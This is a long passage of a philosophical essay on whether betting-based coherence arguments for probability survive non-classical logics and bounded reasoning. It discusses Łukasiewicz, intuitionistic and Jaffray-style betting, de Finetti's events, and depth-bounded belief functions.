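A logic can also allow every degree of truth from 0 to 1. In *Coherence in the aggregate*, Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2015) imagine a global health agency that must choose drugs against several diseases. The agency wants to know whether the outbreak of a given disease will be aggressive, and the answer may be "to degree 0.3". A ticket on "the outbreak will be aggressive" then pays thirty cents.

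Jan Łukasiewicz devised the usual logic for such sentences. It keeps the earlier rules for "not", "and" and "or", and adds a second "or", written ⊕. If θ is true to degree x and φ to degree y, then θ ⊕ φ is true to degree x + y, or to degree 1 if the sum exceeds 1. Mundici, extending a result by Paris, proved that prices in this logic are coherent exactly when they extend to what he calls a state. A state gives 1 to any sentence that is always fully true. It also gives θ ⊕ φ the sum of the prices of θ and φ whenever their degrees of truth can never add to more than 1. Every state is an average of degrees of truth, weighted by ordinary probabilities.

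A price in this logic therefore combines degree of truth with uncertainty about that degree. Suppose two people each pay fifty cents for the ticket on the outbreak. One is certain that the outbreak will be aggressive to degree ½. The other thinks it equally likely to be fully aggressive or not aggressive at all. Their prices differ for a ticket on "the outbreak will be aggressive and it will not be aggressive". That ticket pays the smaller of the degree to which "the outbreak will be aggressive" is true and 1 minus that degree, so it is worth fifty cents to the first person and nothing to the second.

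The bettor with a ticket on O, "the quadrillionth digit of π is odd", is like the second person. She expects to receive either a euro or nothing, and whether a digit is odd is not a vague question. If we represent her uncertainty by marking O half-true, we turn her gamble into a guaranteed fifty cents.

Degrees of truth also complicate learning. Williams suggests that when a person learns a sentence, she should multiply the weight of each case by the sentence's degree of truth in that case, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If the sentence is simply true or false in each case, this is ordinary conditioning. But suppose she is certain that the swatch is exactly half red. Learning R halves the weight of the only case she considers possible, and rescaling restores it, so her probability for R given R is ½. Williams finds this surprising and warns that theories of evidence based on conditional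 probability would need care here.

### Tickets that pay when somebody finds out

In practice, a ticket pays when people find out that a sentence is true, which may happen long after it became true, or may never happen. Harman concluded from this that bets follow intuitionistic logic. In that logic, one may assert "A or B" only if one can establish A or establish B, so "A or not-A" is not a theorem.

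Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, develops Harman's idea with tickets on "O. J. Simpson murdered his wife" and on its negation. A winning ticket pays a dollar plus interest from the day of the bet, so the buyer loses nothing by waiting. Weatherson argues that it may still be sensible to offer less than fifty cents for each ticket, because nobody may ever find out whether he did. A classical bookmaker who objects that the two tickets together are worth a dollar is assuming that one of them will pay, which the buyer doubts.

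Weatherson represents the possible growth of knowledge by a branching tree of stages, where whatever people have established at one stage stays established at later ones. They have established ¬p at a stage when p is not established there or at any later stage they could reach. He proves that prices avoid a sure loss in this setting exactly when they satisfy Paris's three conditions, with "implies" understood intuitionistically.

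Under the economist Jaffray's rule, a ticket on a sentence pays if the information received implies that sentence in classical logic. It agrees with Weatherson's rule about tickets on p and on ¬p, but not about tickets on p ∨ ¬p. Suppose a bettor gives a weight of 0.4 to learning p, 0.3 to learning ¬p and 0.3 to learning neither.

| What she learns | Weight | p | ¬p | p ∨ ¬p (Weatherson) | p ∨ ¬p (Jaffray) |
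|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬p | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| neither | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Price | | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

Her prices in Jaffray's set-up are an example of a belief function, a measure of support introduced by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. Support for p and support for ¬p add up to only 0.7, and the missing 0.3 is the weight she gives to learning neither. Jaffray's theorem is that prices avoid a sure loss under his rule exactly when they extend to a belief function. Instead of Paris's third condition, belief functions obey an inequality:

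P(θ ∨ φ) ≥ P(θ) + P(φ) − P(θ ∧ φ)

There are similar inequalities for three or more sentences.

The usual Dutch book fails. An opponent who buys the tickets on p and ¬p from her pays 0.70. If she learns p or learns ¬p, she pays him a euro and loses 0.30. If she learns neither, she keeps the 0.70. Her average gain is 0.7 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.

Weatherson's main argument for his rule is that it preserves addition. Supporters of belief functions want to allow low confidence in both p and ¬p. Since they remain certain of p ∨ ¬p, they have to deny that the probabilities of incompatible sentences add up. Weatherson allows the same low confidence but keeps addition by giving up certainty in p ∨ ¬p. He adds that he can quickly answer the many arguments for classical probability, because they all rely on classical logic, while anyone who keeps classical logic and gives up addition has to answer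 them one at a time.

Both rules seem reasonable for the tickets they describe. They differ most clearly when somebody learns that at least one of two propositions is true without learning which. Suppose a person expects to find out that p ∨ q is true and nothing more. Under Jaffray's rule, she should price p and q at 0 and p ∨ q at 1. Under Weatherson's rule, these prices expose her to a certain loss of at least a euro. Her opponent sells her the ticket on p ∨ q for a euro and takes the tickets on p and q from her for nothing, and the first ticket pays only if at least one of the others does.

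Jaffray's prices are also closer to classical probability than they look, because the support for p is the ordinary probability that the person will learn something that implies p. The bettor above can have classical probabilities for what she will learn. Her prices for p and ¬p add up to less than 1 only because each ticket pays when she learns that its proposition is true, rather than whenever it is true.

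It may not be possible to tell from prices alone which rule a person is using. In *A logico-geometric comparison of coherence for non-additive uncertainty measures*, Corsi, Flaminio and Hosni (2023) compare Jaffray's set-up with one in which the truth tables settle every bet but the opponent may only sell tickets to the bettor. She then names the highest price at which she would buy, and she may demand more when she sells. Someone who would pay 0.40 for p and 0.30 for ¬p might be using either rule. For more complicated collections of sentences, prices obey different laws in the two set-ups, but Corsi and colleagues prove that for some lists of sentences it is still impossible to tell the set-ups apart.

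### Bets that nobody will settle

In *The epistemic structure of de Finetti's betting problem*, Flaminio and Hosni (2012) attribute to de Finetti the related rule that it is irrational to bet on something that may be true if the players will never ascertain its truth. In *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014) turn this rule into a theorem.

They describe the players' present information, and each state of information the players could reach later, by the sentences it decides. A sentence is a fact if the present information decides it, inaccessible if no reachable state decides it, and an event if the players could reach a state that decides it either way. Suppose a bettor has coherent prices for some events and adds a price for another sentence. The theorem is that a fact must have its truth value as its price, and that an inaccessible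 sentence must have price 0 because anyone who pays a positive price for it will never get any money back.

In one example from Flaminio and colleagues, r is the statement that it will rain tomorrow in Russell Square in London, and d is the statement that some exact number of raindrops fell there last winter. De Finetti's definition allows a price of ½ for both. But nobody counted the raindrops, so Flaminio and colleagues require a price of 0 for both d and ¬d. The ticket on d ∨ ¬d, a tautology, still costs a euro. Jaffray's rule gives the same prices if all the weight is on learning neither d nor ¬d.

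A price of 0 is right for the ticket, but it is a poor measure of opinion. Most people would say the number of raindrops that fell is about as likely to be even as odd, though they would pay nothing for a ticket that nobody can settle. Flaminio and colleagues point out that de Finetti's penalty method does not avoid the problem, because nobody could compute the penalty.

Some sentences have no price in their framework. They suppose, following Heisenberg's principle, that a physicist can learn an electron's position or its energy but not both. Each of the two statements is then an event, but their conjunction is not. This supports Berkovitz's view that de Finetti's events need not include every sentence of a language.

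Another of their examples is "this program will stop". If the program stops, people can see that it has, but if it runs forever, they can't find out by waiting. Flaminio and colleagues argue that nobody can reach a state that decides the statement negatively, since no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem only rules out a single algorithm that works for all programs. People can prove that many particular programs never stop, such as one that searches for an even prime above 2.

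The digit of π is an awkward case for their definition because an event must have a reachable state for each answer, and no correct calculation can end with the wrong parity. O is therefore an event only if the reachable states include a mathematically impossible one. Otherwise O has no price until somebody does the calculation. This is the earlier difficulty about which valuations to admit, applied to states of information.

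### Do the arguments for coherence still work?

Williams argues that people who reject classical logic have the same reasons as everyone else to keep their degrees of belief coherent. His version of the accuracy argument starts with the degree of belief that someone who knew all the facts would have in a sentence of each truth status, which might be ½ for a half-true sentence. The argument from de Finetti's penalty then works as before, with these ideal degrees of belief in place of classical truth values. The betting argument has the same form but uses payments instead of ideal degrees of belief.

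The two arguments can conflict if the ideal opinions differ from the payments. Suppose R ∧ ¬R is half-true, so the ideal opinion about it is ½, but a ticket on it pays nothing. A person who believes it to degree ½ is perfectly accurate, but she loses her money whenever she buys the ticket for fifty cents. Williams says the obvious remedy is to make the payments match the ideal opinions, but he leaves open why they should match and which should determine the other.

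Dietz (2010), in *On Generalizing Kolmogorov*, shows how the price of a bet on a vague sentence depends on what the ticket pays when the sentence is neither true nor false. He considers supervaluationism, on which a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Suppose a person gives a weight of 0.4 to such a sentence being true, 0.3 to its being false and 0.3 to its being neither. If the bet is void when the sentence is neither, as with de Finetti's conditional events, the right price is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. If the ticket pays half in that case, the price is 0.55, and if it pays nothing, 0.40. Dietz prefers the last rule because it alone ensures that a person is never more confident of a sentence than of something it implies. This is a good reason, but it comes from logic rather than from betting. A Dutch book can show something about belief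 only after the payments have been chosen.

Gil Sanchez and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the usual notions of bets and Dutch books are "of doubtful use outside the realm of classical logic" because it is unclear why a degree of belief should be a fair price there. Consider a ticket that pays 12 euros if a sentence is true, 6 if it is half-true and nothing if it is false. The betting argument assumes that someone who believes the sentence to degree ⅓ would sell this ticket for 4 euros. But a fair price is one at which she expects neither a gain nor a loss, and she needs probabilities for all three outcomes to work it out. If ⅓ is her probability that the sentence is true, and she is sure that it is half-true if it is not true, the ticket is worth (⅓ × 12) + (⅔ × 6) = 8 euros to her.

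De Finetti could have ignored this objection, since he explained a probability as a price. It is more serious for Williams, who starts with degrees of belief and argues that they should be coherent. He could reply that a degree of belief is an expected degree of truth, in which case 4 euros is the right price. But that claim is very close to the conclusion he wants to establish.

Gil Sanchez and colleagues suggest replacing the single number with three, one each for the sentence being true, half-true and false. The fair price of a one-euro ticket is then the first number plus half the second, and the usual theorem applies to such prices. They also consider simpler bets, which pay in full if a sentence has a specified truth value and nothing otherwise.

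These simpler bets can expose mistakes that graded tickets do not. Suppose a person gives R probability ¾ of being true and ¼ of being false, and gives R ∨ ¬R probability ½ of being true and ½ of being half-true. Her fair price for a graded ticket on either sentence is 0.75, and these two prices are coherent. But she would pay 0.75 for a ticket on "R is true" and sell one on "R ∨ ¬R is true" for 0.50. The second ticket pays whenever the first does, so she loses at least 0.25.

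This repair makes the betting argument work, but it also brings back classical probability. "R has the value ½" is either true or false, so de Finetti's original theorem applies to bets on it. Even if a person rejects the truth tables for R, her uncertainty about which value R has must still follow classical probability.

### Omniscience about another logic

None of these changes helps the logic student with two rows of her truth table left very much. If the third status means "both true and false", the sentences whose tickets always pay are exactly the classical tautologies, so she still has to price Peirce's law at 1.

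If the third truth value means "neither", no bet on a sentence in Kleene's logic always pays, so a student need not be certain of any sentence. But Peirce's law is true whenever p and q are each true or false, so (p ∨ ¬p) ∧ (q ∨ ¬q) implies it. By the second of Paris's conditions, she can't be less confident of the law than of that sentence. If she is sure that p and q are each true or false, she must therefore be sure of Peirce's law, even if she hasn't finished her truth table.

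Intuitionistic logic allows the bettor to doubt Peirce's law. But Valery Glivenko proved in 1929 that the double negation of every classical propositional tautology is an intuitionistic theorem. She must therefore be certain of "it is not the case that Peirce's law is false", which is just as hard to recognise. She must also be certain of the parity of the quadrillionth digit of π, because intuitionistic arithmetic proves the result of every finished calculation.

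Every piece of information implies every tautology, so under Jaffray's rule the ticket on Peirce's law always pays and must cost a euro. The rule allows for a person who lacks information about p, but not for one who is slow to see what her information implies.

The betting set-ups assume this competence. Weatherson assumes that bookmakers and bettors are "logically proficient", so that once a ticket on one sentence wins, so do the tickets on everything it implies. Flaminio and colleagues assume that the players have no computational limits. A different logic changes which implications a person must respect, but Paris's conditions still require her to respect all of them at once, however long it would take her to find them.

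Jaffray's rule is perhaps the easiest to adapt, because it already settles bets by what a person has learned. The adapted rule would settle them by what she can work out from her information in a limited number of steps. Baldi and Hosni's belief functions of limited depth are based on this idea.

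## Valuations that record information, and reasoning of limited depth

The bettor doesn't know how the coin under her friend's hand landed. A classical valuation still marks H true or false, because it describes the coin rather than her information about it. Baldi and Hosni (2020), in *Depth-bounded Belief functions*, describe her information instead. Their information valuation marks a sentence θ in one of three ways:

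- 1 if she has the information that θ
- 0 if she has the information that ¬θ
- undecided if she has neither

"Undecided" marks a gap in what she knows. It isn't a third truth value, since the coin still shows either heads or tails.

One argument for the change draws on the economist David Schmeidler's complaint that a probability doesn't reflect how much information lies behind it. A person may give heads a probability of ½ both for a coin she has tossed for years and for a stranger's coin. De Finetti used his example of the two urns to argue that such opinions differ only in stability. Baldi and Hosni want the numbers to differ as well, so that someone who knows nothing about the stranger's coin can give little support to heads and little to tails. They blame classical logic, in which θ ∨ ¬θ is a tautology however little anybody knows about θ. Flaminio and Hosni (2014), in *Is probability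 the measure of uncertainty?*, had already asked whether a theory of rational belief should require a probability of 1 for θ ∨ ¬θ.

This argument doesn't require a new logic, because Jaffray's belief functions also allow low support for both θ and ¬θ while keeping θ ∨ ¬θ certain. A better argument concerns the effort of reasoning. In *Rational Beliefs Real Agents Can Have* (2017), D'Agostino, Flaminio and Hosni look for an account of rational belief that "realistic agents, as opposed to idealised ones, can feasibly act upon". They prefer a standard that people can meet, whereas Smithies kept coherence as an ideal that nobody reaches. At LUCI Lab's 2026 workshop, Costanza Larese argued that people are logically obliged to draw an inference only if it is within their reach. Identifying those inferences requires a measure of how hard an inference is.

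### When both parts are undecided

The truth tables still apply when the parts of a sentence have the value 1 or 0. For example, if a person has the information that θ and the information that φ, she has the information that θ ∧ φ. The tables need extra entries for undecided parts. Kleene's tables are an obvious choice, and they make a conjunction undecided whenever both its parts are undecided.

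In *An Informational View of Classical Logic*, D'Agostino (2015) rejects Kleene's tables because of an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Someone glimpses a small animal and can't tell whether it is a mouse or a chipmunk. She will deny that it is both. But if she also can't tell whether it is in the kitchen, she may have no opinion about "it is a mouse and it is in the kitchen". For her, both parts of each conjunction are undecided, but the first conjunction is false and the second is undecided. Baldi and Hosni have a similar example for "or". A website reports that either the username or the password is wrong, and the user accepts this but has neither the information that the username is wrong nor the information that the password is.

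D'Agostino therefore lets some entries in the tables have two possible values.

| θ and φ | θ ∧ φ | θ ∨ φ |
|---|---|---|
| one true, one undecided | undecided | true |
| one false, one undecided | false | undecided |
| both undecided | false or undecided | true or undecided |

Information valuations, like probabilities, are therefore not compositional. In earlier work, D'Agostino and two colleagues proved that no ordinary truth tables with finitely many values produce the same logic.

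### One supposition about Anne

In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Baldi and Hosni report in their 2022 paper that over 80 per cent of subjects answer wrongly when asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one.

The answer is yes, although it can seem to depend on whether Anne is married. If she is, then she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried. If she isn't, then Jack, who is married, is looking at an unmarried person.

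Let J, A and G mean that Jack, Anne and George are married. The premises are J and ¬G, and the conclusion is (J ∧ ¬A) ∨ (A ∧ ¬G). While A is undecided, both conjunctions are undecided, and the table allows the disjunction to be undecided too. To reach the conclusion, a person has to suppose something she has no information about. D'Agostino calls the information she has "actual" and the information she supposes "virtual", and he measures the difficulty of an inference by how deeply she has to nest her suppositions.

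An inference has depth 0 if she needs no suppositions. She may only use rules that follow from the extended tables, such as these:

- from θ and φ, infer θ ∧ φ
- from θ, infer θ ∨ φ
- from θ ∨ φ and ¬θ, infer φ
- from ¬(θ ∧ φ) and θ, infer ¬φ

The definition for greater depths builds on this one. A sentence α follows from some premises at depth k if there is a sentence β such that α follows at depth k − 1 both when she adds β to the premises and when she adds ¬β instead. She may choose β only from the premises, the conclusion and the sentences that occur inside them.

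At depth 0, neither p ∨ ¬p nor any other tautology is derivable, because there are no premises for the rules to apply to. At depth 1, she can derive p ∨ ¬p by supposing p and inferring it, then supposing ¬p and inferring it again. If there is no limit on depth, every classical tautology is derivable.

Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, also has depth 1, because it follows whether one supposes p or ¬p. The logic student did not need all four rows of her truth table, because she could have ignored the value of q.

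Solares-Rojas (2025), in *M. D' Agostino, S. Modgil and C. Larese. Depth-Bounded Reasoning. Volume I*, describes how that book explains the distinction with a Sudoku puzzle. At depth 0 a solver works in ink, filling in a digit only when the clues leave one candidate for a cell. When she has to try out a digit and see what happens, she needs a pencil and an eraser. This suggests an answer to the difficulty the Sudoku raised for Pettigrew, who didn't say when a person counts as having ruled out a grid. On this approach, someone working at depth 0 has to be certain only of the cells she could fill in ink.

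Depth is also a property of a single inference, while the coNP-completeness results concern all sentences at once. For example, D'Agostino can say, without mentioning any other formula, that Peirce's law needs one supposition.

But an inference's depth depends on the details of the definition. Suppose somebody has to answer two puzzles like Anne's about different people, and the conclusion is that both answers are yes. Under the definition above, which Solares-Rojas calls the weak version, she must make one supposition inside another, so the inference has depth 2. A strong version lets her finish one puzzle, keep the result and then start on the other, so the depth is only 1. The strong version seems closer to how people work, since answering two easy questions in a row is not much harder than answering one.

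### From information to degrees of support

Baldi and Hosni use these limited logics to define limited degrees of belief. Baldi, D'Agostino and Hosni (2020), in *Depth-Bounded Approximations of Probability*, give an earlier version of the construction, which goes as follows:

1. The person lists the sentences that her evidence directly supports and gives each a mass. The masses are non-negative and sum to 1. If she has no evidence, she puts all the mass on a blank.
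2. Her support for a sentence φ at depth 0, written B₀(φ), is the total mass of the listed sentences from which φ follows at depth 0.
3. To go deeper, she makes each listed sentence the root of a tree. She picks a sentence β and splits a node α into two branches, α ∧ β and α ∧ ¬β.
4. She divides the mass of α between the two branches in whatever proportion she thinks right.
5. After at most k such splits along any branch, Bₖ(φ) is the total mass of the leaves, or end points, from which φ follows at depth 0.

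We can rebuild the bettor's opinions about the bent coin and the digit of π in this way. She starts with a mass of 1 on a blank. She supposes H, and gives 0.6 to H and 0.4 to ¬H. She then supposes O on each branch and divides its mass equally between O and ¬O.

| | H | ¬H | O | H ∨ O | O ∨ ¬O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B₂ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

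At depth 1 she hasn't thought about the digit, so even O ∨ ¬O has no support. At depth 2 the leaves are the four complete descriptions H ∧ O, H ∧ ¬O, ¬H ∧ O and ¬H ∧ ¬O, with masses 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Each settles every sentence about the coin and the digit by the ordinary truth tables. B₂ is therefore the probability function we obtained by averaging over four valuations.

The same method works for any probability function over n variables and takes n levels of supposition. Baldi and Hosni prove that every probability function is the limit of a sequence of these belief functions. They also prove, conversely, that every closed sequence converges to a probability function. Roughly, a sequence is closed if the person keeps splitting leaves until they settle every sentence.

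When the depth of reasoning is limited, a person's support for a statement can depend on what she supposes first. In an example from Baldi and colleagues, a person with no evidence considers p ∨ q. Her support for it is 0.5 if she first supposes p and gives it 0.5, but 0.4 if she first supposes q and gives it 0.4. They record her belief at depth 1 as the interval from 0.4 to 0.5. At depth 2 the order no longer matters. For instance, if she gives 0.3 to p and q both being false, her support for p ∨ q is 0.7 whichever she supposed first.

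This final value lies outside the interval, which only measures how much her choice of supposition matters. Baldi and colleagues use plausibility, defined as 1 minus the support for the negation, to find the range that still contains the final value. The person who supposes p has no support yet for "neither p nor q", so her range for p ∨ q runs from 0.5 to 1.

They also assume that she chooses the suppositions that settle as many of her questions as possible. They want to say how someone with limited powers should reason, so they ignore how she might waste them. Under this assumption, a tautology that she can derive at depth k has support 1 at depth k. If ψ follows from φ at depth k, her support for φ may exceed her support for ψ for a while, but at some greater depth it no longer can. The requirement never to be more confident of a sentence than of its consequences therefore takes effect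 gradually.

The student who was 80 per cent confident of Peirce's law gets little from this. Her support for the law is 0 at depth 0 and 1 at depth 1. If we drop the assumption, she could make a poor choice and suppose p → q. If p → q is false, then p is true and the law follows, but if p → q is true, she can't derive the law without a further supposition. Her support for the law is then whatever mass she gives to "p and not q". This could be 0.80, but only if she were 80 per cent confident of "p and not q", which has no bearing on how likely the law is. Support measures the weight of the cases in which she has finished the proof, whereas her 0.80 was an estimate of how the unfinished cases would turn out.

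### Tickets that pay at a limited depth

We can also describe these degrees of support as prices. Suppose that a ticket on φ pays one euro if φ follows at depth 0 from the leaf where the person ends up, and nothing otherwise. The price Bₖ(φ) is the average of these payments weighted by the masses, so the same geometric argument as before shows that nobody can make a Dutch book against her. At depth 0, with no evidence, a ticket on p ∨ ¬p never pays, so 0 is the right price for it.

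But no ordinary bookmaker offers such tickets. If the ticket on p ∨ ¬p pays when the sentence is true, and she sells it for nothing, her opponent collects a euro from her whatever happens. He needs only one supposition to see this. Her support for a sentence is dangerously low as a guide to what she should charge people who can reason further than she can. It makes more sense as the highest price she should pay for a ticket until she has thought further.

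### Red, yellow and green

An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are yellow or green in unknown proportions. Daniel Ellsberg used an urn like this in 1961 to challenge the view that people's opinions are probabilities. Many people would rather bet on red than on yellow, but would also rather bet on "yellow or green" than on "red or green". No probabilities fit both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than yellow, and the second requires the opposite, because green adds the same probability to both of its options.

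Baldi and Hosni apply their construction to the urn. The evidence directly supports two sentences, "red" with a mass of 1/3 and "yellow or green" with a mass of 2/3. Neither "yellow" nor "green" follows from these at depth 0. To reach depth 1, the person splits the second sentence into two branches, one where the ball is yellow and one where it isn't. On the branch where it isn't yellow, "green" follows at depth 0. If she divides the 2/3 equally between the branches, each colour gets 1/3.

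| | Red | Yellow | Green | Yellow or green | Red or green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B₀ | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B₁ with an equal split | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

B₀ fits the preferences that probabilities can't fit, because it gives red more support than yellow, and "yellow or green" more than "red or green". B₁ with an equal split is an ordinary probability function, and someone who followed it would be indifferent in both cases.

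It is odd that thinking makes this difference. A person who supposes that the ball is yellow learns nothing about how many yellow balls the urn contains. The construction would let her assign all of the 2/3 to yellow or all of it to green. Many people who fully understand the urn keep Ellsberg's preferences, and it seems wrong to say they stopped thinking one step too early.

The construction handles missing evidence and unfinished deduction in the same way. In both cases, a person has mass on a sentence that doesn't yet settle her question, so she supposes something and divides the mass. This is harmless in the example of Anne's marriage, because the conclusion follows on both branches whatever the proportions. But it is a problem for the urn, where the answer depends entirely on the proportions and reasoning alone can't determine them.

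A simpler rule would distinguish the two. She could leave the masses where her evidence put them, and count as support for φ the mass of every listed sentence from which φ follows at depth k. Yellow would have no support at any depth, while support for p ∨ ¬p would rise from 0 at depth 0 to 1 at depth 1. As k grows, these numbers approach a classical belief function like that of Jaffray's bettor. Baldi and Hosni's 2020 paper gives conditions under which Dempster and Shafer's belief functions are limits of depth-bounded ones, so the framework can accommodate this rule. The rule would give up the goal of reaching a probability only where the evidence doesn't provide one.

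### How much searching is that?

Baldi and Hosni's other main result is that, for a fixed depth k, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether some belief function of depth k fits a given list of constraints. The corresponding problem for classical probability is NP-complete. Deciding only whether a conclusion follows from premises is faster still. If the premises and conclusion have n symbols in total, it takes time proportional to at most n² at depth 0, and nᵏ⁺² at depth k, provided the reasoner may suppose only sentences that occur in the problem.

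A polynomial running time can still be very long. Finding the best suppositions may require comparing many forests, which are collections of the trees described above. A tree of depth k can split in up to 2ᵏ − 1 places. If S is the set of sentences she may suppose, there are up to |S| choices at each place, which gives Baldi and Hosni's bound of |S|^(2ᵏ − 1) forests. With 50 sentences and depth 3, the bound is 50⁷, or about 7.8 × 10¹¹. A computer that checked a million forests a second would need nine days. At depth 4 the bound is 50¹⁵, and the same computer would need nearly a trillion years.

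These figures are upper limits, and a clever program might avoid most of the search. But at depth 3, for a problem of this size, listing all the classical valuations takes far fewer steps than listing all the forests. If the 50 sentences all occur within a single sentence, at most 25 of them can be variables, since joining 25 variables takes at least 24 uses of "and" or "or". A complete truth table for 25 variables has about 34 million rows. The bound on forests becomes smaller than the number of classical valuations at around 90 sentences, when both exceed 10¹³. The theorem is about what happens as problems grow with the depth held fixed, so it doesn't show that people or computers would find limited belief functions easier to use on the problems they face.

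### Contradictions below the surface

D'Agostino assumes that nobody can have both the information that θ is true and the information that it is false. This excludes only contradictions that are visible at depth 0. Suppose that four informants, all of whom a person trusts completely, tell her four things:

- p ∨ q
- p ∨ ¬q
- ¬p ∨ q
- ¬p ∨ ¬q

At depth 0 she can infer nothing about p or q, and she puts a mass of 1 on the conjunction of the four reports. She then supposes p, and infers q from the third report and ¬q from the fourth. If she supposes ¬p instead, she infers q from the first report and ¬q from the second. Both branches are contradictory, so neither may have any mass, but their masses must add up to the 1 she put on the conjunction.

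Baldi and Hosni exclude such hidden contradictions by assumption. This makes the mathematics work, but people with limited logical powers are the ones who may hold contradictory information without noticing. In general, checking that a set of sentences hides no contradiction is as hard as the problems the theory was meant to avoid. A person who reasons at depth k could check her sentences down to that depth in polynomial time, but she might still find a contradiction at depth k + 1. She would then have to revise what she took her evidence to be.

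Suppositions raise the same difficulty. Let T be a theorem that is too deep for her to prove but that she finds likely. The natural way to represent this is to suppose T with mass 0.9 and ¬T with mass 0.1, but ¬T is a hidden contradiction. If the assumption covers suppositions, she must give T mass 1 and ¬T mass 0, which makes her certain of a theorem she hasn't proved. If it doesn't, she can give T 0.9, but a later proof of T will leave no branch for the remaining 0.1. The obvious repair is to delete the contradictory branch and rescale the other masses, as Pettigrew does when somebody rules out a case. The masses would then no longer simply divide from one level to the next, and the theorems about limits would need new proofs.

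### A digit at depth 0

Depth counts suppositions, and a person who computes a digit of π doesn't make any. She follows a procedure whose every step has one outcome. A computer does the same with electronic gates that combine ones and zeros, and we can describe each gate in propositional logic. If g₁ and g₂ are the inputs of an "and" gate and g₃ is its output, two sentences describe the gate:

- (g₁ ∧ g₂) → g₃
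- g₃ → (g₁ ∧ g₂)

If both inputs are true, g₁ ∧ g₂ follows, and then g₃ follows from the first sentence. If either input is false, g₁ ∧ g₂ is false, and then g₃ is false by the second sentence. Neither case requires supposing anything. "Or" and "not" gates work in the same way.

A complete description of this kind for a computation of the quadrillionth digit of π would be finite but enormous. The parity of the digit would follow from it at depth 0, however many gates there were. A bettor whose evidence included this description would have to be certain of the parity at once, although the record computation for π stopped well short of that digit. If O is a bare letter and she has no such description, the parity doesn't follow at any depth. Measured by propositional depth, the digit is therefore either within everyone's reach or beyond it, regardless of the work needed to compute it, and the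 puzzle about Anne is harder than the whole computation.

D'Agostino acknowledges that a person may overlook even easy consequences and that depth-0 reasoning uses resources, but he leaves both points aside. One could add a limit on the number of steps, like the one Bjerring and Skipper use. The bettor would then face two limits, one on suppositions and one on steps, and the limit on steps would by itself explain why she hasn't computed the digit.

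### Quantifiers, comparisons and exam answers

The digit might look different in a language with "every" and "some", where a proof can be hard because it has to consider many objects. D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil (2021), in *Towards Depth-Bounded Natural Deduction for Classical First-Order Logic*, illustrate this with points and arrows, simplifying an older example that Hintikka discussed. Whenever a red arrow joins two points, a third point lies between them, connected to both by green arrows. Whenever a green arrow joins two points, a third lies between them, connected to both by blue arrows. If the point at the start of a blue arrow is coloured, so is the point at its end. The problem is to determine whether the same holds for red arrows.

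If a red arrow runs from a to b and a is coloured, then b is coloured too. There is a point c between a and b, joined to each by a green arrow. These two arrows give two more points, d between a and c, and e between c and b. The colour spreads from a to d, then to c, e and b. No premise involves more than three points, and the conclusion involves only two, but the proof needs five. Hintikka considered such inferences informative because they introduce new individuals. He still counted every inference of propositional logic as uninformative, including those that no known method can handle quickly.

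D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil combine Hintikka's idea with propositional depth. In *Hintikka on the informativeness of logical deduction*, D'Agostino and Larese (2023) say that their hierarchy measures the largest number of individuals that a person must consider together, and that only some of its rules introduce new individuals. In *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic*, D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil (2025) develop the approach by explaining what it is to have the information that an "every" or "some" sentence is true, and by giving matching rules of proof.

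In the 2021 system, whether a conclusion follows at depth k is decidable, although Church proved that first-order logic as a whole is not. Decidability guarantees only that the computation will end, not that it is tractable. A proof about a remote digit of π introduces many numbers one after another, so counting individuals might capture some of the work that propositional depth misses. But counting only the individuals that a reasoner must consider together could miss that work again, because someone computing a digit can forget most intermediate results along the way. Baldi and Hosni's belief functions cover only propositional sentences, so they can't yet use either count.

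Another extension uses comparisons instead of numerical masses, since people often judge one thing at least as likely as another without putting a number on either. In *Logical Approximations of Qualitative Probability*, Baldi and Hosni (2021) found conditions under which limited versions of such comparisons approximate those that come from a probability. Classical reasoning about comparisons is also intractable, so Baldi later presented limited structures at LUCI Lab's workshop for which it is tractable. Comparisons would suit the bettor who thinks odd and even equally likely but has no reason for a particular split between two branches, though, like the masses, they don't explain where her judgment comes from.

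Experiments are needed to find out whether depth matches what people find difficult. The puzzle about Anne and the sentence p ∨ ¬p both have depth 1, but most people fail the puzzle and hardly anyone hesitates over "it is raining or it isn't". Federica Conte, speaking at the same workshop, tested two theories on the answers of more than 36,000 prospective psychology students. The theories were depth-bounded logic and the theory of mental models, which holds that people reason by imagining the situations that the premises allow. The problems included 34 propositional inferences of varying complexity, 31 syllogisms with words such as "all" and "some", and 11 of other kinds. Conte reported that the predictions matched the answers in some cases and did badly in others. D'Agostino said in his talk that there may be no single correct measure of depth, and suggested a family of measures that depend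 on context and may have several dimensions.

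## Prices that change as proofs are found

Depth-bounded belief functions count only the cases in which a person has finished a proof, but mathematicians often trust a conjecture long before anyone proves it. Many were confident of the unproven Riemann hypothesis for decades, and their confidence could rise or fall as they thought about it, without any new observation. I. J. Good called a probability that changes through thought alone "evolving", and later "dynamic".

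Good's example was chess. The rules and the position determine whether White can force a win, so a logically omniscient player would give that claim a probability of 1 or 0. A real player who looks a few moves ahead might give it 0.6, then lower that to 0.3 after finding a strong defence for Black, even though the position has not changed.

On this view a probability belongs to a stage of reasoning, but that alone doesn't explain why 0.6 was a better opinion than 0.1 before she found the defence. Garrabrant and colleagues raise the same difficulty for proposals like Hacking's, which let a person ignore an implication until she has proved it. They propose a theory, called logical induction, of what her probabilities should be in the meantime.

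### A market that never closes

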